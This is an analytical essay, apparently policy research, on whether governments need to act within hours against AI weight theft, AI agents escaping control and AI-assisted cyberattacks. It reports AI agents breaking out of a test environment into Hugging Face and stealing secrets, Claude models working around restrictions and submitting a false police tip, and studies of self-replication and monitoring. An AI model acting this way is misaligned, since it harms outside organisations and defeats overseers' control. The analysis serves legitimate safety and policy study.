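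A good objection to this argument is that stolen weights can do nothing until they run on powerful hardware, so a government that moved quickly could deny the thief that hardware and make the theft nearly useless. If so, the harm could still be prevented after the transfer ends, and the first hours might matter a great deal.

How well this works depends on how much hardware the model needs. The main constraint is memory, because the chips have to hold the weights while the model runs. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight, for a total of 640 gigabytes. The hypothetical 2-terabyte model would fit on four servers, or 32 chips. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly run models at half or even a quarter of their original size. At a quarter, the weights would take up 500 gigabytes and fit on one server.

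A government might plausibly keep a criminal group from assembling the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, but it can't realistically keep everyone in the world from renting or buying the single server needed to run a stolen one. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, $1,000 buys at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words, which is far more than someone needs for help planning a cyberattack or designing a weapon.

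Denying a thief computers is more promising when the thief wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to automate AI research. That would probably take hundreds of servers or more. A group without them would have to rent or buy them over weeks or months, and cloud companies and chip sellers would have records of the orders. Officials would have weeks to act, and H would stay roughly flat during that time. Chip restrictions could help in those weeks, although they would do little about machines the thief already owns. A state with its own large data centres could start on the first day, and no foreign government could order them shut down.

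Hours would matter if the thief had already rented a large cluster from a company under the government's jurisdiction. Suspending the account would stop the work at once, while a two-day delay would allow two more days of large-scale use. A careful thief would also keep a copy elsewhere and try another provider, so suspension would only delay the misuse. The objection therefore supports having a fast way to alert cloud companies and monitoring large purchases of computing power for months. It gives much less support to a general power to issue emergency orders against the developer, who no longer controls the stolen copy.

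### How hard the weights are to steal

Because so little works after a theft, most of the protection has to be in place beforehand. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels according to the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies
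- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states

RAND compiled the measures for each level from interviews with 32 experts and from written sources. The experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some argued that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Developers don't publish enough for outsiders to judge their security levels with confidence. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would leave them exposed to well-resourced states. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind says it meets SL2, and xAI says it can keep a motivated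 non-state thief from taking its critical model information. The post accepts Google DeepMind's claim but considers xAI's very implausible.

RAND has become more hopeful about SL5. In 2024, it considered the level not yet attainable and thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

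One SL4 measure, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system, would give defenders more time by forcing even a successful intruder to transfer the weights slowly. At a million bits a second, copying the 2-terabyte file would take about six months, or 12 days after 16-fold compression. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The limit would be easiest to apply to models that the developer has not yet released, because a service with millions of customers has to send out a lot of data.

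## AI agents acting outside their developers' control

An AI agent outside its developer's control is already running, unlike a stolen model, which does nothing until the thief runs it. The agent may be able to take over more machines or start more agents while people are still working out what has gone wrong. If governments ever have only hours to act, it seems likely to be in a case like this. But the main loss-of-control scenarios seldom involve a deadline of hours, and in the best-documented incident so far, the developer had more than six weeks of warning signs.

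### How much time the scenarios allow

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* comes closest to describing a response window. After a highly capable system starts operating independently, there is a short phase when it still depends on computers that someone can identify. Once it has backup copies elsewhere, containing it becomes much harder. How long this phase lasts would depend on how quickly the system could copy its weights and find the computers and money to run them. The automated scramble for resources could end much sooner than "slow capture", in which institutions gradually come to depend on AI over years.

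The paper calls for "extremely high-confidence verification" before its most drastic measures, such as shutting down power, but acknowledges that officials may not get it quickly. In a fast emergency, they would have to take these highly damaging steps on weaker evidence than the paper calls for.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, begins at a much later stage. In this RAND study, a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and officials already know that it threatens catastrophe. Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice:

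- **Nuclear detonations in space**, to damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, and other nuclear powers might retaliate.
- **An internet shutdown.** Disabling the central servers of the internet's naming system would leave most lookups working for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the records. A capable AI might not need the names at all.
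- **Specialised AI programs** that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. These are still speculative.

He concludes that none of them is likely to be reliable. In this scenario, the government has very little time and no effective way to use it, so the first premise of the argument for emergency power holds but the second fails.

RAND has also rehearsed this late stage in four exercises, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Because the exercises opened with the cyberattack already under way, they could test how officials deliberate, but not whether officials could have learned of the attack in time to prevent it.

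*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts loss-of-control scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. A fast government response would probably matter most in the bounded cases. Stix and colleagues expect society to first reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and resources for one malfunction to cause a disaster. That malfunction might be sudden, but people could have restricted the system's access long before.

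Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect control to erode gradually and list seven warning signs. One is an AI system obtaining resources without authorisation, for example by acquiring extra permissions or recruiting people to help it. Officials who watched for such signs might have months to act.

| Scenario | Copying and spread | Computers and money | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Ability to replicate is a warning sign | The system may gain control of significant resources | Depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring |
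| Vermeer | Already global, or about to be | The system takes over other people's machines and needs no human maintainers | Officials already know |
| Stix and colleagues | Depends on the access the system has | People grant resources, or the system takes them | Needs close monitoring by people and AI |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Probably gradual | The system goes beyond its authorised resources | Earlier, smaller incidents give warning |
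| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | A narrow window before backup copies exist | Identifiable at first, widely distributed later | Outside the paper's scope |

These scenarios explain why the time to respond might be short, but they do not establish how short. In them, most of the difficulty is in detecting the problem, which an emergency power would not make easier.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

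In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI had intended to isolate the test environment from the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have material that would help them pass. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI published a detailed chronology in a technical report that August.

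| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent with internet access it should not have. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents' activity. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 5 July | After an internal system fails, staff find evidence of a break-in and take it offline. |
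| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after making repairs. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. |
| 11–13 July | Agents take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
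| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its investigation to the Hugging Face break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 23 July | By this date, OpenAI has locked down the weights of the research model and its relatives. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

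The June decision now looks like the biggest missed opportunity. Staff had traced suspicious activity to a particular test, and stopping it would have disrupted little beyond OpenAI's own research. C in the rule for acting on uncertain evidence was therefore small, and even a modest chance of serious trouble would have justified a pause. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had still not recognised by early July that the agents' communications with one another were significant.

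The companies came close to making the connection sooner, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. Neither company realised for at least another three days that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

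### When governments found out

Law enforcement knew about the break-in by Thursday 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and reported it, so the police were probably told within about three days of its detection. However, Hugging Face did not know which AI model was behind the attack when it made the report, so the police could not have known either.

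The public record doesn't establish which agency heard first or when. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that Reuters had reported contact with the FBI, but the timing was still unclear on 29 July and the FBI declined to comment. It had also declined to comment six days earlier for Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. OpenAI's table of key events doesn't list any notification of a government. The record therefore shows only that officials could have known OpenAI's models were responsible by 21 July, when the company made its public statement.

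The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These steps were investigative, and OpenAI and Hugging Face had begun containing the incident before OpenAI's role became public.

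The delays vary greatly in length:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First internet access (26 May) to Hugging Face break-in (11 July) | 46 days |
| First monitoring alert (27 June) to break-in | 14 days |
| Renewed internet access (8 July) to break-in | 77 hours |
| Renewed internet access to the alert on 19 July | 276 hours |
| That alert to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI linking the events to telling the public | About 1 day |
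| Government decision time | None, as no containment order is known |

### Whether an order within hours would have helped

A government would have had to stop the tests before 11 July to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Nothing published suggests that any official knew about the tests by then. By 16 July, Hugging Face had told law enforcement, but the agents had already taken the data. It also would not have been obvious who should receive an emergency order that day.

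A faster report from OpenAI could have given the government time to act before the break-in. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in their national security case for an AI system. Such a case would presumably include a claim that the test environment was secure. OpenAI opened its security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, so the government would have heard by 19:50 on 6 July, more than four days before the break-in. If the alert on 27 June had counted as such an event, the government would have had almost two weeks' warning.

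Officials would still have had to disagree with OpenAI's staff, who thought it safe to resume after the repairs. A government without its own experts might well have accepted their judgement. But it would have had four days to ask outside specialists to examine the system first, so a power to act within hours would have added little.

The case for a rapid order is strongest after 20 July. By then OpenAI had identified the research model as a likely cause, but it did not lock down the weights until 23 July or stop all training and use until 25 July. An order on 20 July could have brought these steps forward by several days. Because only a small number of employees used the model, halting it by mistake would have had almost no effect on the public. In hindsight, the order would probably have prevented little harm, since OpenAI had already blocked the test and its chronology lists no further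 break-ins by the model. But officials could not have known that on 20 July, and a legal power to compel OpenAI to stop the model would have been valuable if it had refused.

Response time mattered most on 19 July, inside OpenAI. An alert came at 12:03, and the first runs were stopped at 17:37. In between, agents gained control of more of the company's own systems and, at 14:43, obtained 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. To keep the agents from obtaining the secrets, OpenAI's engineers needed only to stop the test, but a government would have had to learn of the alert, understand it and get an order carried out within two hours and 40 minutes.

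The Institute for Security and Technology rated this incident and others that summer Level 2 on its warning scale, the level for isolated incidents in real use. The episode would probably count as a deviation in Stix and colleagues' terms. The break-in was serious, but OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them. The incident is therefore strong evidence of slow detection, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer could not stop its model.

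### Faster ways to stop a model

OpenAI has since set itself faster targets. Its August report describes monitors that read models' written reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to be stopped.

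If both steps had taken their full 30 minutes on 19 July, the pause would have come an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but it is easier to recognise an incident that is already known than a new one. The system's usefulness will also depend on how often it raises false alarms.

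OpenAI has paused work several times since July. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). During that second pause, DiMolfetta reported OpenAI's disclosure that its advanced models may have targeted government websites (*OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*, 2026). Former officials had warned in August that AI agents might unintentionally break into government systems.

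These pauses show that a developer can halt valuable work for days without a government order, but other developers may not do so, especially if a competitor is about to overtake them. This is a good reason to give officials some legal power to compel a halt, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would, though not necessarily within hours.

*Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. After the 19 July alert, OpenAI took more than 5.5 hours to begin stopping the runs. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If OpenAI had stopped everything 35 seconds after the alert, the total delay since the agents regained internet access would have fallen by 2 percent, from about 282 hours to 276. That would have protected many of OpenAI's own secrets but would not have helped Hugging Face.

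Anthropic took even longer to detect its incidents. In late July, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached real systems belonging to three organisations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The earliest had occurred about three months earlier, in April. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

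In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam and apparently did little harm. The police had received it immediately, but nobody there knew that it came from an AI system. Making government decisions within hours instead of days would not have shortened the two-month delay.

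### Whether an AI system could copy itself first

The strongest reply is that these incidents are a poor guide to what a more capable AI system could do. The agents in July were trying to pass a test. A more capable system acting to avoid shutdown could hide its activity, copy its weights to other computers and keep running after its developer had switched off the original. It might have copies in several countries by the time anyone had gathered four days' worth of evidence.

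Some evidence suggests that AI systems can copy themselves under favourable conditions. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could create a separate working copy of themselves. The test gave the systems access to their own model files, which developers of leading models try hard to protect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list copying weights to an external server among the behaviours researchers have seen. However, such experiments often use dummy files and prompts that encourage the behaviour.

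*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute, tests the abilities a model would need to replicate itself: getting money and computers, copying out model weights, and setting up copies that keep running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model had a success rate above 50 percent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that last, and Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. That conclusion applies to models from early 2025 and may already be out of date.

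The incidents of 2026 suggest that some of the remaining obstacles are weakening. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software site. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. Claude failed to get money for a number, but it found a free email provider and completed the registration another way. It then published a software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, which shows that a small program can spread quickly to strangers' machines. But the package was not a copy of Claude, and the machines did not need enough memory to run one.

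OpenAI's chronology records stolen passwords, code and private data, but no copying of model weights. The agents appear to have kept running on OpenAI's computers even while they controlled machines elsewhere, which is why OpenAI could stop them. On 19 July, however, agents using a different unreleased model found stolen keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Harm can therefore continue after a model is stopped, even if it never copied itself, so someone also has to find and cancel the keys and passwords it stole.

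An AI system copying its own weights would face the same limits as a thief stealing them. For the hypothetical 2-terabyte model, the transfer could take hours. Each copy would also need 32 chips, which would cost roughly $1,500 a day to rent at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, unless the system stole the computing power. These limits would be much weaker for a smaller or compressed model.

Suppose such a system doubled its number of copies every six hours. There would be 16 after one day and 256 after two. If nobody noticed for 276 hours, as in July, the system would have run out of suitable computers long before then, because continued doubling would require about 70 trillion copies. A government that then decided in two hours instead of two days would gain almost nothing. If developers noticed within an hour, there would probably still be only one copy, and they could cut off the transfer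 themselves. In both cases, the reply supports automatic monitoring and shutdown much more strongly than it supports faster decisions by ministers.

A government could do more if the system copied itself more slowly. If the number of copies doubled every three days, there would be about 14 after 276 hours and around 60 percent more two days later. The developer could describe what to look for but could not shut down machines belonging to other companies. A government could warn cloud companies under its jurisdiction and, if any refused to cooperate, order them to suspend the suspect accounts. A delay of a day or two could matter, provided the copies were on machines the government could reach and the system had no dormant copies elsewhere.

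## Cyberattacks carried out with AI

Cyberattacks are the only one of the three kinds of incident whose speed anyone has measured across many real cases. Some measurements suggest that even a response within a few hours could be too late, because an intruder can move from the first computer to a second in under a minute. Other parts of an attack take weeks or months, so how quickly a government must act depends on which part it could interrupt.

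### How security companies time an attack

An attacker first looks for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or an employee who can be fooled. To use a program flaw, the attacker builds an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. After getting into one computer, the attacker spreads to others and then steals or damages something. The victim may discover the attack at any point, often after the harm is done. Security companies publish figures for three of the intervals between these events.

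| Measure | Starts | Ends | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Someone publishes a flaw or a patch for it | Attackers first use the flaw | −7 days (average) |
| Breakout time | The intruder enters | The intruder reaches another system | 29 minutes (average) |
| Dwell time | The intruder enters | Someone discovers the intrusion | 14 days (median) |

The average breakout time comes from CrowdStrike (2026) and covers criminals, not government spies. The fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike reports a 65 percent increase in average speed since 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

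Median dwell time, by contrast, rose from 11 days to 14, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Google-owned Mandiant bases its figures on its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, and it attributes the rise to spies and insiders who put stealth first. In espionage cases, dwell time can reach four months, according to *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. The summary also reports that Mandiant's average time to exploit is negative because attackers routinely use flaws before anyone has published them or released a patch.

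CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell protection against the attacks they measure, and a breakout time of 29 minutes helps them market automated defences. Their figures may be right, but they come from the cases these companies saw, not a random sample, and a change from one year to the next could partly reflect a change in customers. Dwell time also excludes undetected intrusions, so the real median is probably longer than 14 days.

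The breakout and dwell figures come from different sets of attacks, but an attack that was typical in both respects would spread within half an hour and then go unnoticed for two weeks. As in the invented ten-day example, deciding in two hours instead of two days would shorten the total delay only slightly, by 12 percent.

### What AI has changed

The best-documented attack in which AI did most of the work is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. In its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The attackers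 got into only a few of the targets. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic took about ten days to map the campaign. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company could stop Claude's part in the attack on its own, and officials could not have warned the targets before Anthropic knew who the targets were. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company published few technical details that outsiders could use to check it.

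Newer models can carry out more of an attack without human help. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps from first scouting to full takeover and would take a human an estimated 20 hours or so. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done, and it averaged 22 steps. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company. However, developers have released stronger models since then, so the result probably understates what current models can do.

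Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike reports that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89 percent, but that label could cover anything from a better-written scam email to a largely automated break-in. In November 2026, the FBI blamed North Korea for FaceStealer, a scheme that combined hijacked messaging apps with deepfake videos. It took $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). AI seems to have made the deception more convincing without making the theft fast. At the average rate of about $730,000 a day, a two-day delay would have cost about $1.5 million.

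### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it. Binance published its own account on 3 November, and Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) quotes it at length. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives further details.

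| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer who works on Binance's wallets clicks on a malicious advertisement and downloads a tampered programming tool. Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the passwords, but the attackers have learned who works on the wallets. |
| September | A second engineer, interviewing for a job that does not exist, downloads a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer. |
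| 20 October | From that computer, the attackers use one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of the first engineer and a third. |
| 29 October, 17:15–19:56 | The attackers log on to the third engineer's computer, use credentials stolen from the first and start a malicious script. |
| 20:05–20:09 | Five wallets send out 233 million units of the currency XRP. |
| About 20:25 | Most of the money has gone. |
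| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer takes place. |
| 31 October | The FBI blames North Korea and publishes a list of the thieves' addresses. |
| 12 November | The US Justice Department announces court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. |

Someone had to act before 20:05 on 29 October to save all the money. Binance received a warning in June, and its response was sensible but too narrow. It had another chance during the nine days after 20 October, when the attackers controlled its engineers' machines. A government able to act within hours could have used those nine days only if somebody had noticed the intrusion, and in that case Binance could have removed the attackers itself.

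Once the transfers began, the thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes. They kept taking smaller amounts for more than three hours, even though Binance had moved to suspend withdrawals. They had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate its accounts, and Binance had to invent a procedure for revoking the permissions while the theft was going on. A tested procedure would have helped more than an official's order to hurry, since the company was presumably hurrying already.

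A limit on how fast money could leave would also have helped. Suppose Binance's wallets could not send more than $100 million an hour without a separate approval. In the 3 hours and 51 minutes between the first transfer and the last, the thieves would have taken about $385 million, assuming they could not also lift the limit. The $100 million figure is hypothetical, and a real limit would have to let customers withdraw large sums on a busy day.

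### The race to freeze the money

Some of the stolen money was in dollar tokens, digital coins that a company issues and aims to keep worth one dollar each. The issuer can block any wallet that holds its tokens. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main wave of transfers, and Circle froze 823 million of its own three minutes later. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, counts more than $2.3 billion frozen within an hour of the alarm.

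Two weeks later, the total frozen was just over $2.7 billion. About 85 percent of that had been frozen in the first hour, so later efforts by companies and governments added little. This is the clearest case so far of an action that loses its value within hours, or even minutes.

Private companies froze the stolen funds. The US Secret Service says it worked with the industry and the Justice Department within minutes to identify and freeze them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Nothing published shows how much the agency added to what Tether and Circle would have done anyway. It may have helped a good deal, since an issuer is more comfortable blocking a billion dollars when a federal agency confirms the theft. But that confirmation requires an official whom issuers can reach and trust, not a new emergency power.

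A freeze is also easy to undo. If Tether blocks the wrong wallet, the owner loses access only temporarily, so C in the rule for acting on uncertain evidence is small. The Justice Department got court authority for the slower, permanent step two weeks after the theft, and a judge will normally decide who owns the recovered money. Waiting for the judge did almost no harm because the money could no longer be moved.

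No order could have frozen the rest in the same way. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) estimates that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion. According to Novaknown, this was in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. Several trading platforms said they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions. An exchange can refuse to cash in stolen coins, but only if it recognises them. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the thieves moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate they would have used nearly 7,000 wallets in the two days before the FBI published its list of addresses. Elliptic warned that static lists would not catch them. Issuing the FBI's list a day earlier would not have solved the problem, because exchanges needed a list that updated itself.

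### How much AI mattered at Binance

Security experts disagree about whether the Binance hack was an AI attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an engineer's permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. His company sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he stands to gain from attention to the fake interviews.

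Others suspect that AI played a larger part. Pointing to the complexity and precision of recent attacks, experts told Bloomberg that the hackers may have used models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees (Constantin, 2026, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*). Nobody has confirmed this, and skilled people with months to prepare could also be precise. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought the laundering afterwards was probably done by ordinary automation under human supervision, not by an AI agent.

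Segal's argument is stronger on the public evidence, although Binance has not explained exactly how the attackers used its tool. The dispute makes little difference to how quickly a government would need to act, because a simple script can empty a wallet in four minutes and a cleverer one would not have left officials noticeably less time. If AI helped, it probably helped during the months of preparation. Cheaper preparation would lead to more attacks, and shorter preparation would give victims fewer chances to notice an attack before the attackers move the money.

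### Whether faster attacks need faster governments

An intruder who spreads through a network after 29 minutes has usually done so before the victim, and therefore the government, knows about the intrusion. A government that decides in two hours is already too late to stop that spread, and it would still be too late if AI cut the average breakout time to five minutes. The breakout figures therefore don't support the argument, sometimes made by supporters of emergency powers, that governments must act faster because attackers now work at machine speed.

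The defence therefore has to be on the network already and act without human approval. Security software can disconnect a computer that starts behaving strangely, and a wallet can block an unusually large transfer until a second person approves it. The owner can let these systems act on weak evidence because their mistakes do little harm. Suppose an alarm has a 1 percent chance of being true, a real attack would do 100 units of damage, and wrongly disconnecting a laptop would do 0.01 units. Disconnecting the laptop at once is right if waiting would make even 1 percent of the attack's damage unavoidable.

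Officials could not act on every report of an attempted attack. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 before reporting the one that succeeded. That is about one every five days at a single company. An emergency office that took a call about each of them, and about similar attempts at every bank and exchange, would soon have to ignore most calls or sort them automatically.

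Governments could help by requiring defences in advance, such as limits on withdrawals from exchanges. Even if such a rule took a year to write, it could reduce losses more than an order issued an hour after a theft.

### What a government can still do in hours

A government can do more for organisations that the attacker has not yet reached than for those already hit. If one victim finds the malicious file or the exploit, the government can warn others to look for it. A warning does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, and it becomes less useful with each new victim. The main obstacle to warning others is often that the first victim may not yet understand what happened or may not want to talk about it.

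In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to patch a flaw. A directive it issued in 2021 set a default deadline of two weeks for newly discovered flaws that attackers were already using, and allowed shorter deadlines for grave risks. In July 2025, CISA gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler, a product that many organisations use for remote access. The government therefore already has the power to order emergency patches for federal systems, but CISA can't use it to command private companies.

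Shortening a patching deadline from two weeks to one day reduces exposure to attacks much more than shortening it from one day to a few hours. If attackers start using a flaw a week before it is published, which is Mandiant's average, and CISA issues a patching order on the day of publication, an agency that patches at the last moment is exposed for 21 days under a two-week deadline. A one-day deadline cuts that to eight days, or 62 percent less. A two-hour deadline would cut the remaining exposure by only about 11 percent, and a rushed patch can break the system it is meant to protect.

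Seizing an attacker's servers is usually slower. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* reports that US authorities disrupted the infrastructure behind FaceStealer after the scheme had been running for 18 months. Speed matters more when a server is actively sending commands to infected computers, though here too a willing hosting company can act without an order.

### When many victims are hit at once

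The best argument for a fast central response is that AI could let one group attack thousands of organisations at once. A shortage of skilled people has limited how many intrusions a group can run at the same time, but the 2025 campaign suggests that this limit is weakening. Each victim would see only the attack on its own systems, so someone would have to recognise the pattern and warn everyone else. They would also have to decide which hospitals and power companies get help first, because there would be too few specialists to help them all.

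The benefit of a faster decision depends on the pace of the attack. Suppose 10,000 organisations share a flaw, and a warning protects every one that the attackers have not yet reached. The table uses invented numbers to compare a warning after 12 hours with one that comes 46 hours later, the same delay as in the earlier examples.

| Organisations attacked per hour | Still safe at hour 12 | Still safe at hour 58 | Lost to the delay |
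|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,880 | 9,420 | 460 |
| 100 | 8,800 | 4,200 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a government that took two days instead of two hours to issue a warning would lose slightly more than half of what it could have saved. This kind of cyberattack supports the claim that governments must act within hours more strongly than any other, and it is plausible enough to prepare for. But AI could also push attacks from the middle row into the bottom one, where both warnings come too late. The table also overstates how much a government's warning would save, since many organisations would need days to act on it.

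A warning doesn't require emergency powers. Those powers would matter if a compromised supplier shared by thousands of organisations refused to disconnect itself. An order to disconnect it could stop the attack, but could also cut off every hospital that relies on the supplier. C would then be high, so officials would need good evidence before giving the order.

An AI developer may see the pattern before the government does. In 2025, Anthropic could see the whole campaign because the attackers were using its model, while each of the 30 or so targets could see only its own part. No developer would have that view if the attackers ran a stolen or freely available model on their own machines. A government agency that collects reports from victims might then be the only one able to connect them, if victims report quickly. One reason they may not, Segal points out, is that an employee who fell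 for a fake job interview would have to admit to looking for another job.

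## Past cyber crises

Governments had to respond to large cyberattacks long before attackers had AI. Six well-known cases from 2003 to 2021 have detailed timelines, so we can check who contained each attack and whether a quicker official decision would have helped. The table gives local times except for Slammer.

| Case | Start | Detection | First private containment | First major government act | What that act achieved |
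|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 25 January 2003, just before 05:30 UTC | Within the hour | Network operators block its traffic within an hour | Public warnings later that day | Nothing against the spread, which was over |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017, about 9 am | By early afternoon | A researcher registers a web address that afternoon | NHS England declares a major incident at 4 pm | Helped hospitals keep treating patients |
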